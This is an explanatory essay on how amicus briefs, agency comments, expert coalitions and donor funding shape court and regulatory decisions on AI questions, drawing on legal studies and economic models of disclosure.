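# How organised expert advocacy influences courts and regulators that decide AI questions

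## How outsiders put arguments before courts and regulators

Judges and regulators settle many of the legal questions that artificial intelligence raises, such as whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books without permission, whether a government department may exclude an AI company from its contracts, and what safety tests the developer of a powerful model must run. Each decision affects many more people than formally take part in it. Companies, trade associations, academics and campaign groups therefore organise to send judges and officials written arguments about how they should decide, often with long lists of signatures.

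In the United States, outsiders mostly make these arguments to courts in amicus briefs and to agencies in public comments. An agency making a rule has to answer the serious comments it receives, but a court may ignore an amicus brief.

### Amicus briefs

An amicus brief is a written argument filed in a case by someone who is not a party to it. The filer is called an amicus (plural amici), from the Latin *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court." Despite the name, most amici want one side to win. They can show a judge a legal argument or a fact that the parties left out, but they cannot appeal or settle the case, and they speak at oral argument only if the court allows it.

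The US Supreme Court generally declines to address issues that only an amicus has raised, but there are rare and important exceptions. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, Kearney and Merrill's study of every case argued there between 1946 and 1995, points to *Mapp v. Ohio*, the 1961 decision that barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence. The Court overruled one of its own precedents in that case, although only an amicus, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had asked it to.

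How hard it is to file depends on the court, and the Supreme Court has very few barriers. Private filers used to need the consent of both sides or, failing that, the Court's permission. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, litigants overwhelmingly consented and the justices nearly always gave permission where they did not. The Court's clerk, Scott Harris, explained that the requirement no longer usefully screened filings, and the Supreme Court (2022) dropped it from 1 January 2023. Under Rule 37 of the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), an amicus still needs a lawyer admitted to practise there, must file within seven days of the brief it supports once the Court has agreed to hear argument, and must disclose in a footnote any outsider who helped pay for the brief. Under the same rule, a brief with nothing new in it "burdens the Court, and its filing is not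 favored", but the Court does not reject such briefs at filing.

Outsiders used to find it much harder to file briefs with the Supreme Court. In the late 1940s campaigners sent it large numbers of briefs in cases about Communism, including the prosecution of the "Hollywood Ten", and Kearney and Merrill report that the tone annoyed some of the justices. The Court began to refuse nearly every request to file. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, took this as a signal to withhold the government's consent too. Filings fell and stayed low through the 1950s. After two justices complained in print about the government's blanket refusals, the Solicitor General relented in 1957, and by 1959 the Court was granting far more requests than it denied.

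The table shows what happened next. Its first five rows come from Kearney and Merrill, and the last comes from Franze and Anderson (2020), *Amicus Curiae at the Supreme Court*, an annual count by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter.

| Period | Amicus briefs filed | Argued cases with at least one | Briefs per argued case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1955 | 531 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 1956–1965 | 743 | 33% | 0.6 |
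| 1966–1975 | 2,042 | 54% | 1.6 |
| 1976–1985 | 4,182 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 1986–1995 | 4,907 | 85% | 4.2 |
| 2019–20 (one term) | 911 | 97% | 16 |

The Court heard only 8% more cases in the last of those decades than in the first, so a heavier docket does not explain the rise. Easier filing explains part of it. But the number of briefs filed after 1970 was well above what Kearney and Merrill projected from the 1960s filing rate, which means that groups also came to want to file more. Filing has kept growing. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reports that the average rose from nine briefs per case in 2010–11 to 16 in 2019–20, and Muller (2024), studying which causes law firms support, collected 3,280 briefs from the four terms that began in 2018 to 2021.

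A few cases attract so many outside briefs that the average overstates the number filed in an ordinary one. In *Which Supreme Court cases are actually important*, the economist McKee puts the typical recent case at 10 to 14 briefs, while a 2024 dispute over whether cities may punish homeless people for sleeping outdoors drew 110. McKee treats the count as a rough measure of how much a case matters to outsiders, because a brief still costs money to draft and print, and a shoddy one may lead the Court to ignore the filer next time.

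The federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, review trial court decisions and hear many direct challenges to agencies. They still lightly restrict who may file amicus briefs. Under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the federal government and the states may file freely, but everyone else needs the consent of all parties or the court's permission (Cornell Legal Information Institute, *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*).

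The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal appellate rule on amicus briefs proposed abolishing filing by consent, so that every private amicus would have to ask a judge for permission (Eid, 2025, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*). Lawyers for plaintiffs and lawyers for defendants, who seldom agree on procedure, both objected. The committee received more than 400 comment letters and dropped the plan, according to the appellate law blog post *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). The rulemaking committees withdrew the rest of the package, which was mostly about disclosure of funders, in March 2026 (Eid, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*). A revised version was approved that June for submission to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, according to U.S. Courts' *Sen. Whitehouse and Rep. Johnson (23-AP-K)*,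 but the older text still governs.

District courts, where lawsuits begin, have no national rule on amicus briefs, though some have written their own. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2015) requires private filers to get the judge's permission, even if the parties consent, and to explain why no party already represents their position adequately. Where there is no local rule, judges decide case by case, and they differ. *Proposal for Federal Rule of Civil Procedure on District Court Amicus Briefs* (Shapiro, 2021) compares two decisions. In one, the court wanted an amicus only if a party lacked competent counsel, the amicus had an interest in a related case, or it had something unique to offer. In the other, the court accepted a brief even though the plaintiffs had good lawyers and the brief repeated some of their arguments. Shapiro and two colleagues at the firm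 Gibson Dunn, who file such briefs for corporate clients, wanted a uniform rule. The committee on civil rules considered the idea but did not adopt it.

Two recent orders show how much discretion judges have over amicus briefs. In July 2025, a federal judge in Boston refused an individual's brief in a suit by Harvard University (Burroughs, *Electronic Order*, 2025). The judge relied on a 1970 precedent that tells district courts to "go slow" unless the amicus has a special interest or the existing lawyers need help. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted five requests at once in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War (Lin, *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, 2026). The judge also let anyone else file without asking on the company's motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. Supporters of the motion had until the next afternoon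 and opponents had five days, which favours groups that already have a draft and a list of signatories.

Briefs at this level are still uncommon. The Gibson Dunn lawyers counted them in about 0.1% of civil cases, or some 300 cases a year, compared with 1–2% of cases in the courts of appeals.

### Notice and comment

Federal agencies write far more binding law than courts or Congress do. The dissertation chapter *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* cites an estimate that puts their share above 90%. For most important rules, an agency must follow the notice-and-comment procedure that Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

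The agency first publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Courts also expect the agency to disclose the main data behind the proposal so that outsiders can challenge them. Anyone may then submit comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, without hiring a lawyer, paying a fee or showing a stake in the outcome.

After the deadline the agency must consider the comments it has received and publish a final rule, with a statement of its reasons that answers the significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) the federal appeals court in Washington limited these, roughly, to comments that bear on the decision and would require a change in the proposal if the agency accepted them. The agency must therefore answer an engineer's letter showing that the required test cannot detect the hazard, but not a letter that says only "I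 oppose this". The agency may change its rule in response to comments, but if the final version is not a logical outgrowth of the proposal, it has to publish again and take new comments.

Anyone harmed by the rule may then sue, and a court will strike the rule down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a rule fails this test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Opponents can therefore use an unanswered comment against the rule in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not properly answered comments asking whether the rule still made sense if some states dropped out of it. Well-advised groups write their comments with a later lawsuit in mind, partly because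 courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised in time.

The dissertation chapter finds little evidence that judges are persuaded by, or even know, what share of public comments favoured a rule. Judges do pay attention to whether people had the chance to participate, and rules that drew more participation are more likely to survive in court. That could be because participation protects a rule, or because agencies take more care over rules that attract attention.

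An agency can also ask for views before it has anything to propose, by publishing questions in a request for information or an open consultation. The US Copyright Office did this in its 2023 inquiry into AI, which led to a series of reports. This stage is attractive to advocates because officials have not yet committed themselves. But since the exercise creates no binding rule, the agency has no duty to answer significant comments, and there is usually nothing for a court to review. Officials can adopt a submission's reasoning without acknowledgement, or leave it unread, and they don't have to explain either choice.

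### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, an outsider who wants to address a court, known as an intervener, needs the court's permission. In judicial review, an intervener who behaves unreasonably or takes over the case may have to pay the other side's costs. Outsiders make many more of their arguments through government consultations. Ministers often have no legal duty to hold one, but once they do, the courts require them to consult while the policy is still open to change, give enough reasons and time for a proper reply, and consider the replies conscientiously. This duty is weaker than its American equivalent, since British officials need not answer each serious point.

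Member states and EU institutions have a right to intervene in cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union, while private groups must show an interest in the result. When a national court refers a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, an outside association generally cannot take part unless it had already joined the national case. The EU treaties require the European Commission to consult widely before it proposes laws, so groups that would file an amicus brief in US courts tend to answer a Commission questionnaire in the EU.

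### The three groups that compete over AI

Developers are the companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the trade associations that represent them. They want courts to treat training on copyrighted material as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four statutory factors. Most developers would also prefer a single, light federal standard to a different safety law in each state, though they disagree about how much regulation they can accept.

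Rights holders are the authors, publishers, studios and others who own copyright in the material that developers train on. They want developers to ask permission first and pay.

Safety organisations are non-profit groups and research bodies whose main concern is harm from advanced AI. They want binding duties on developers, such as testing before release, reporting serious incidents, and allowing outside checks on both.

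### What counts as influence

All three groups have reason to tell their members and donors that their submissions work. Influence here means the difference between the decision a judge or regulator made and the decision the same person would have made without the submission. Nobody sees the second decision, so influence has to be inferred. Influence can also be harmful, as when a submission misleads a judge into a worse ruling.

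Advocates usually offer citations, or something else that is easy to count, as evidence of their influence. But a judge may cite a brief that changed nothing, simply because it supports a conclusion the judge had already reached. The Supreme Court cited some 103 briefs by groups of scholars between the 2015 and 2024 terms, but Legalytics' *The Rise of Scholars Amicus Briefs* acknowledges that far less is known about whether those citations reflect persuasion or mere justification. Kearney and Merrill also found that the briefs the Court cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those it did not cite.

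How often a group is on the winning side is no better a measure of influence, because a group that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not anyone reads its briefs. More sophisticated statistics have a similar problem. *The Utility of Text* (2014) compared models of the justices' votes with and without amicus briefs and treated the improvement in prediction for each justice as a noisy measure of amicus influence, but cautioned that this does not imply causation. Briefs may help predict votes because the lawyers who write them can also foresee the likely outcome.

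An invitation to testify or a seat at an agency's round table shows that a group has access to officials. Officials may invite a group because they already agree with it, or because leaving it out would look bad.

A losing brief can still have influence. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the ACLU asked the Supreme Court to forbid the police from questioning suspects in custody without a lawyer present. The Court refused to go that far and required warnings instead. But Kearney and Merrill show that the majority opinion draws extensively on the argument and authorities in the ACLU's brief. The brief may have changed the Court's reasoning, which is the part of a decision that binds later courts, without changing the result.

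Agencies are somewhat easier to study than courts, because a published proposal records what officials meant to do before the comments came in, while judges publish no draft before the briefs arrive. In the dispute over Rule 29, for example, the committee had written that it wanted to end filing by consent, but kept it after more than 400 letters arrived. The letters may not be the only reason, since the committee also faced the prospect of legal challenges.

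## How expert coalitions are assembled and paid for

Many of the amicus briefs in a large Supreme Court case follow a single plan drawn up by lawyers on one side. For *The Amicus Machine*, Larsen and Devins (2016) interviewed 26 Supreme Court specialists, who had together argued more than 400 cases before the Court, to learn how these plans are made. They conclude that a growing number of briefs no longer fit the usual picture of amici, in which interest groups decide for themselves to lobby the justices.

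The planners are a small group. Reuters journalists, cited by Larsen and Devins, found that 66 of the roughly 17,000 lawyers with business before the Supreme Court took part in 43% of the cases it agreed to hear from 2004 to 2012. Large firms began building Supreme Court practices after 1985, when Sidley Austin hired Rex Lee, President Reagan's first Solicitor General. By 2016, 38 states had their own solicitor general's offices, and several law schools ran clinics where students worked on Supreme Court cases with experienced litigators.

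### Recruiting and directing the amici

Kathleen Sullivan, a leading Supreme Court advocate, calls the person who recruits the right filers the "amicus wrangler". The wrangler starts by planning the message. Brigitte Amiri of the ACLU described this process in *Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about whether a company with religious owners had to cover contraception in its staff health plan. Organisers on the government's side held a call to choose the points they wanted the Court to hear, and then who should make them. The government's side ended up with 23 briefs, most of which the organisers knew about in advance.

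Several specialists told Larsen and Devins that nobody can win a major case without briefs from experts such as historians, social scientists and doctors, because the Court's opinions now contain so many factual claims. Larsen and Devins compare the wrangler to a trial lawyer picking expert witnesses. The selection is similar, but amici, unlike expert witnesses, do not face cross-examination.

The wrangler also divides the arguments among the briefs. In a 2005 challenge to state laws against shipping wine directly to out-of-state customers, Sullivan and her co-counsel recruited lawyers to write the supporting briefs. One brief set out the history, and another explained how states could protect minors and collect taxes without a ban.

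Sometimes a party's lawyer finds someone to write an amicus brief before any group has agreed to file it. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), Jeffrey Fisher of Stanford represented a man whose floating home the city had treated as a vessel. Fisher wanted to show the Court that floating homes are generally more like houses than boats, which was easier to do with homes in Seattle and Sausalito, California, than with his client's home in Florida. He approached the floating-home associations in both places, but they had no money for a brief. He then found a former Supreme Court clerk from Sausalito, working at a law firm, who would write one for free, and the associations agreed. Justice Breyer cited the brief in the majority opinion. The associations had a stake in the question, but they would probably have stayed out of the case if Fisher had not found someone to write for them.

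Collecting further signatures takes less work. In *The Benefits of Being Wrangled* (Above the Law, 2016), a public interest lawyer describes how a group joins a coalition brief. A like-minded organisation invites the group to sign, the staff discuss whether to do so, someone may edit the draft, and the group becomes an amicus if it signs.

In high-profile cases, the lawyer coordinating friend-of-the-court briefs has too many volunteers. When Neal Katyal represented a Guantánamo detainee in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a challenge to trials by military tribunal, more than 150 groups proposed briefs. He feared that the strongest would be overlooked among so many. He declined to give the blanket consent that parties customarily gave, spent hundreds of hours talking groups out of filing, and settled on 37 briefs. He also got permission to put a short label on each cover naming the issue it dealt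 with, and had a lawyer at another firm oversee the effort. The Supreme Court stopped requiring the parties' consent in 2023, so a lawyer who wants fewer briefs there now has to rely on persuasion.

Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*, a set of docket statistics, covers 15,481 briefs in cases from the terms that began in 2017 to 2025. Of the 6,700 filers other than the federal government, three-quarters led only one brief. Such a filer has no reputation with the justices to protect. Larsen and Devins argue that the specialist lawyers behind many of the briefs do have one, and so have reason to keep unreliable claims out. They concede that the system is "clubby" and that people who can afford the best advocates may get more of the Court's attention. Much of their evidence comes from the specialists, who have reason to think well of the arrangement.

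### Who pays for the briefs

Coordinating amicus support can be expensive. *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* was a copyright dispute over the resale of imported textbooks. According to the publisher's brief in a later dispute over legal fees, the other side's lawyers had billed more than $531,000 for "soliciting and coordinating amici support".

Law firms often charge little or nothing to write amicus briefs. Larsen and Devins found that 31 leading firms filed 304 amicus briefs between July 2013 and October 2015, compared with 113 briefs as lead counsel for a party. Sullivan attributes this to the Supreme Court hearing so few cases that many specialists can take part only as amici. Firms also benefit because a visible Supreme Court practice attracts paid work in other appeals courts and helps recruit the justices' former clerks, to whom firms were offering signing bonuses of $300,000. A brief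 for an industry can also introduce a firm to company lawyers who may hire it for other work.

The firms work for free where they see a benefit. In 2016, eight of them joined a coordinated amicus campaign for a petition about birthright citizenship in US territories, which offered prominence rather than fees. A group with a dull or unpopular cause can expect less free help and will need a budget. In the Supreme Court Report data, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, led the most briefs, with 320, followed by the US Chamber of Commerce with 263 and the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports free enterprise, with 172.

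### Scholars' briefs

In a scholars' brief, a group of professors sign as experts on the subject. Copyright professors have signed such briefs in a suit that the owner of Westlaw, a legal research service, brought against an AI company, and AI researchers did much the same in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War. ABA Journal reports that scholars filed three briefs at the Supreme Court in the 1985 term and 56 in the 2010 term.

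Richard Fallon, a professor at Harvard Law School, is the best-known critic of the practice. In *Scholars' Briefs and the Vocation of a Law Professor* (2012), he argues that many professors compromise their integrity by joining such briefs too readily. He counted at least one scholars' brief in 30 of the 85 cases the Court decided in its 2010 term, and remarked that a public law professor whom nobody asks to sign "is not much of a scholar". He points out that the request often comes from a party, or from a firm or organisation whose interests match a party's. The professor then puts an academic reputation behind a document that somebody else wrote to win the case. Fallon refused to sign a brief supporting the 2010 health-care law, although other scholars did, because he thought the brief's treatment of the historical evidence lacked nuance.

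Fallon accepts that professors can legitimately try to influence the law, and that an argument for a judge may need a different form from one for a journal. But he wants them to insist on certain standards before they sign a brief they have not written.

Blackman (2016), a law professor, recalls in *Scholars Letters* a barrage of invitations early in his career to join briefs in his fields. Nobody offered him money, only the chance to have his name on a Supreme Court brief, and he had no part in the drafting. *Richard Fallon on Law Professor Amicus Briefs* (2011), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that some signers do not even skim the brief, and advises law clerks to ignore the names of professors who signed but did not write it. The post reflects one person's experience, and nobody seems to have surveyed signers to find out how many read what they sign.

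Amanda Frost, another law professor, defended scholars' briefs in a reply that Blackman (2012) quotes. She argues that professors' jobs don't require them to write or sign briefs, so they have no reason to do it unless they sincerely want the result and think a reasonable argument supports it. A lawyer at an anti-death-penalty group might file in every capital case, while a professor with the same views can choose which cases to file in. She concludes that scholars' briefs are "at least a shade more credible" than most.

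Frost's reply gives a reason to believe that the signers mean what they sign, but Fallon's main complaint is that they have not done the work that would make their signatures informative. A professor can sincerely want a result and still not know whether the brief describes the history correctly. Unpaid signing may also have rewards, since Blackman's invitations offered a young academic a line on a Supreme Court brief. A judge also learns less from fifty signatures if they all came from one organiser's list.

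### Donations and the comments that follow them

Money can shape a coalition long before anyone drafts a submission. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied this in comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Large American companies often give to charity through foundations, which must list every grant on a form they file with the Internal Revenue Service. The study matched these grants to the comments that companies and non-profits sent to agencies, to identify non-profits that had recently taken money from a company that commented on the same rule.

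Bertrand and colleagues found that shortly after a company donated to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits were. They checked whether the comments used similar words while taking opposite sides, and found that this did not explain the resemblance.

When a company commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the company's comment if the company's recent grantees had also commented. Bertrand and colleagues infer that companies use charitable grants to induce favourable comments, and that officials, unaware of the grants, may mistake these comments for independent support.

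Companies give to groups that already agree with them, which is an innocent explanation for part of this. It would explain why a group's views have long resembled its donor's. It explains a change shortly after the money arrives less well, though a company could also time its gift for a group that was about to speak up anyway. A grant can matter even if it changes no one's mind, because a group that already agreed with the company can use the money to hire staff and write more comments. Officials then hear more from that group than from equally sincere groups without a donor.

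The finding about the agency's wording is harder to interpret. Agencies must answer significant comments, so an agency that rejects an argument at length will still repeat its language. If several groups make the same argument, officials may have to discuss it more fully even if they don't accept it. A company might also recruit its grantees to comment on rules it already expects to go its way. The finding therefore links the grantees' comments to more official attention to the company's argument, but doesn't establish that the comments changed the rule.

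In a companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is two and a half times what companies give each year through political action committees, which pass money to candidates, and equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending.

### What filers must disclose

A private amicus at the Supreme Court must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of its brief and whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it. It must also name any outsiders who helped pay, but need not name its own members or lawyer. The Court's clerk has explained that the justices use this information to decide whether to step aside from a case and how much credibility to give the brief. Rule 29 imposes much the same duty in the federal courts of appeals.

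These rules allow a good deal of coordination. Lawyers for a party may recruit amici freely. The specialists whom Larsen and Devins interviewed disagreed about when editing becomes authorship, and one was willing to add comments in the margin but not to rewrite sentences. A coordinator who does not represent a party can edit much more heavily without triggering disclosure, which is one reason to use an outsider, as Katyal did in *Hamdan*.

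The exception for members also lets a donor pay for a brief anonymously by joining the organisation and then contributing as a member. The judges' advisory committee on appellate rules called this "easy evasion". The version of Rule 29 that it sent forward in 2025 would require organisations to name anyone who gave more than $100 for a brief and had been a member for less than a year.

That version was on course to take effect on 1 December 2026 but was withdrawn in March, so the existing Rule 29 remains in force. In April the advisory committee voted five to one, with one abstention, to drop the requirement about new members, and in June the standing committee above it unanimously approved the revised text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must still approve it, and Congress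 must have the chance to block it. Abusive Discretion reports that a separate disclosure rule at the same stage could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest, and Rule 29 has to go through the same steps.

Under the revised text, which Eid sets out, an amicus would have to:

- describe its identity, history, experience and interests, and explain how its brief will help the court;
- give the date of its creation if it is less than a year old;
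- disclose whether a party or its lawyer wrote or paid for any of the brief, or holds majority control of the amicus;
- name any non-member, other than its lawyer, who gave more than $100 towards the brief.

A party that knew an amicus had failed to disclose the party's involvement would have to disclose it itself. The $100 threshold would loosen the present rule, which requires disclosure of outside gifts of any size, and make it easier to crowdfund a brief.

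Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Hank Johnson pressed the judiciary for stronger disclosure rules after failing to get them through Congress. The advisory committee argues for disclosure because judges sometimes care who is speaking, and a group with a bland name may be paid to speak for someone else. A party that controls an amicus can also avoid the length limits on its briefs.

Opponents rely on the freedom to join a group privately. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from obtaining the civil rights organisation's membership list because exposure put members at risk of reprisals. Lawyers who oppose the amendments say donors to less popular causes would also stay away if a court filing named them. National Taxpayers Union's *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* adds that the proposal drew wrongly on campaign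 finance law, because funding a legal argument differs from funding a candidate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the judiciary of letting itself be drawn into partisan politics. The executive committee of the Judicial Conference shared the worry about privacy, and both the committee and the public raised the objection about new members.

Neither side has good figures. A member of the advisory committee thought the extent of the problem was unclear, and funding that nobody reports is hard to measure. Opponents have not counted the donors a twelve-month rule would deter.

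Even the rejected version would not have revealed the kind of money Bertrand and colleagues traced. The committee considered making amici name their large general donors, but decided against it because people give to organisations for many reasons unrelated to a brief. A company can therefore support a non-profit's general budget for years, and the non-profit can file a brief on the company's side without disclosing the funding.

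Agencies learn even less about commenters. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to reveal who funds them, and the federal lobbying registration law exempts written comments in a public proceeding. The EU goes further, requiring non-commercial organisations that want to lobby its institutions to name, in its transparency register, any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget.

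### Who funds the groups that argue about AI

In the United States, a private foundation must publish its grants, but most other non-profits, including trade associations, may remove donors' names from the public copy of their tax returns. Most first-hand evidence about AI advocacy therefore comes from funders and groups that choose to publish it.

Several safety organisations and policy centres depend on a few large donors. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public grants database lists $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and about $5 million in 2022 for the Center for AI Safety. It also lists $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, so the same funder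 has supported groups that now oppose each other. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

Developers and rights holders mostly work through trade associations, which their members fund through dues. The Computer & Communications Industry Association lists Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. Google publishes the names of the associations and other policy groups it supports, but not how much it gives them. The Copyright Alliance includes the film studios' and record companies' trade associations. A judge who looks up one of these associations can quickly see whose interests it represents, which is harder with a non-profit that takes a general grant from a company.

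The AI developer Anthropic joined Amazon, Walmart and the insurer Chubb in asking the federal judiciary for tighter disclosure rules on investors who finance lawsuits, according to Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule*. The request concerns funding for the parties to a case and would not apply to the funders of amicus briefs.

No public register lists the funding of individual AI researchers. A professor's grants from a developer may appear in the acknowledgements of a journal article, but current court rules do not require the professor to disclose them in a brief unless the money was meant for that brief. The revised Rule 29 would require a description of the amicus's "interests", and judges would have to decide whether that includes a research grant.

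## What a judge or regulator can learn from interested experts

Whether a judge should care who paid for a brief depends on whether the judge can check what it says. A judge can check a legal argument without knowing anything about its author. A claim about how a language model stores the books it was trained on is much harder to check, so the judge has to decide how far to trust the people who signed the brief. Economists and political scientists have studied the conditions under which such trust is justified, and AI disputes often don't meet them.

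### Three models of judging

Kearney and Merrill set out three models of how judges decide, and amicus briefs matter for a different reason in each.

Under the legal model, judges look for the result that the statutes, precedents and policy arguments best support. The Supreme Court's Rule 37 rests on this assumption in encouraging briefs that raise relevant matter the parties missed. If the model is right, a brief helps its side when it contains good new information. Ten repetitive briefs should have no effect, or even hurt their side by wasting the justices' time.

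Under the attitudinal model, which dominates political scientists' work on the Supreme Court, justices have fixed political preferences, vote accordingly and supply the legal reasons afterwards. They need little more than the question in the case and an outline of the facts, so amicus briefs should have no measurable effect. Kearney and Merrill allow for rare exceptions. A justice who favours organised religion might not know which side to take when a fringe religious group fights the tax authorities, and briefs from mainstream churches would help. In a variant of this model, justices also anticipate how Congress, the president and the states will react, so they would read the Solicitor General's briefs closely and the states' briefs more carefully than usual.

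Under the interest group model, judges have no strong views on most questions and want the approval of organised groups, either for their own reputations or for the Court's standing. They can learn what they need from the covers of the briefs, which show which groups care and which side they support. Kearney and Merrill draw this model from Justice Scalia's dissent in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Court let psychotherapists refuse to testify in federal court about what patients had told them. Fourteen briefs, mostly from associations of therapists and social workers, supported the privilege, and none opposed it. Scalia was not surprised, since in his view no "self-interested organization out there" pursues the truth in the federal courts. If the model is right, a side's chances improve as its lead in briefs grows, and the quality of the briefs hardly matters.

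Kearney and Merrill's data gave cautious support to the legal model, the only one of the three in which a judge learns much about the question itself. In the interest group model a judge learns who wants what, and in the attitudinal model at most which outcome fits their preferences. Agency officials probably combine these motives. They have to answer the substance of significant comments, but they also depend on politicians who notice which groups are angry.

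### When rival advocates bring out the truth

Even a judge or regulator who wants only the right answer has to get much of the information from people with a stake in the outcome. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on such information. In their model, the parties may withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, because the listener can check their claims. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible buyer wonders about the models missing from it.

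Scepticism of this kind can be enough by itself to bring out the facts. Suppose a regulator asks a developer how many of ten safety tests its model passed, and the developer can prove the number. A developer with ten passes will publish the result. The regulator therefore takes silence to mean nine or fewer, which gives a developer with nine passes a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until only a developer with no passes gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. It works without an opponent if the regulator knows what information the developer has and what the developer wants.

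Milgrom and Roberts then considered a listener who is less shrewd, or does not know which questions to ask. Competition can make up for this if the parties' interests are opposed enough that, whenever the listener is heading for a wrong decision, one of them gains by correcting it. Suppose a developer and a safety organisation both know all the facts. If an official is about to write a stricter rule than those facts justify, the developer gains by producing the facts the official is missing. If the rule is too lax, the safety organisation gains by producing them.

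This can happen only if there is an opponent. In *Jaffee*, people who might one day need a therapist's testimony had no association to speak for them. Milgrom and Roberts also warn that competition alone generally does not protect a naive listener when the parties' interests are not opposed enough. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists some later models in which competition brings out more information and others in which it brings out less.

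The order in which the parties speak can matter too. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) models a decision-maker who hears two opposed parties speak publicly in turn. The first party's report sets the burden of proof the second must meet, and in the efficient equilibrium both tell the truth. Supreme Court briefing is a little like this, since amici on the responding side file after their opponents. When an agency sets one deadline for all comments, most groups cannot answer each other. Some agencies add a second round for replies, as the US Copyright Office did in its 2023 inquiry into AI.

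### Why two partisans may search harder than one investigator

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have the facts, but in practice someone has to find them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. An official is considering whether to make a rule stricter or looser. A search for evidence in favour of a stricter rule succeeds 30% of the time, and so does a search for evidence in favour of a looser one. The rule stays as it is if both searches succeed, because the findings cancel out, or if both fail.

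The official cannot see how hard an investigator worked, and so can reward only results. An unchanged rule might mean that the investigator found evidence on both sides or never looked, so the investigator gets credit only when the rule changes. One search gives a 30% chance of a change and two searches give a 42% chance, so the second search adds only 12 percentage points. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one side.

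Suppose instead that each search is done by a different partisan, who wants the rule to move in the direction that search could support. A partisan wins if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 21% of the time, and never wins without searching. Searching is therefore worth 21 points to the partisan, compared with 12 to the investigator, so the partisan is more likely to do it.

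Each advocate will withhold whatever hurts their side. Relying on advocates still works if the other side is looking for the same material, nobody can fake the evidence, and the parties gain when the decision goes their way. Amici and commenters fit the last condition well, and the official does not have to pay them.

Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found a similar trade-off with a single adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts from a different opinion about the facts. As their disagreement grows, the adviser investigates more but discloses less of the resulting evidence. The decision-maker is still better off with an adviser who disagrees somewhat than with one who fully agrees.

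Judges can also do their own research. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes a 1998 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, which compared two biased reports from the parties with one unbiased finding by the judge. Shin favoured the biased reports because the judge can place the burden of proof on the side more likely to hold the evidence, and learn from that side's silence. He favoured them even when the judge's own research was on average as good as the parties' information. Like Milgrom and Roberts, Shin assumed that parties can hide evidence but cannot misstate it, an assumption that *Competition in Costly Talk* drops.

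### Where AI questions break the assumptions

One side holds much of the evidence in AI disputes. A developer has its models' training data, internal test results and incident logs, while safety organisations and rights holders mostly see what it releases. Lawyers in a copyright suit can demand some of the unreleased material, but amici cannot. If the developer withholds a damaging result, nobody on the other side can produce it, so the correction that Milgrom and Roberts rely on does not happen.

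Scepticism is also a weaker remedy here. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) discusses two reasons why silence need not be bad news. The party may not have the information, as when a developer never ran the test, or disclosure may harm the party for reasons unrelated to the decision, as when a list of ingredients reveals a drink's secret recipe. A developer that describes its training data gives information to its rivals and perhaps to future plaintiffs. It will disclose only results that help it more than the disclosure harms it, and an outsider cannot tell whether it kept quiet because of a bad result or a trade secret.

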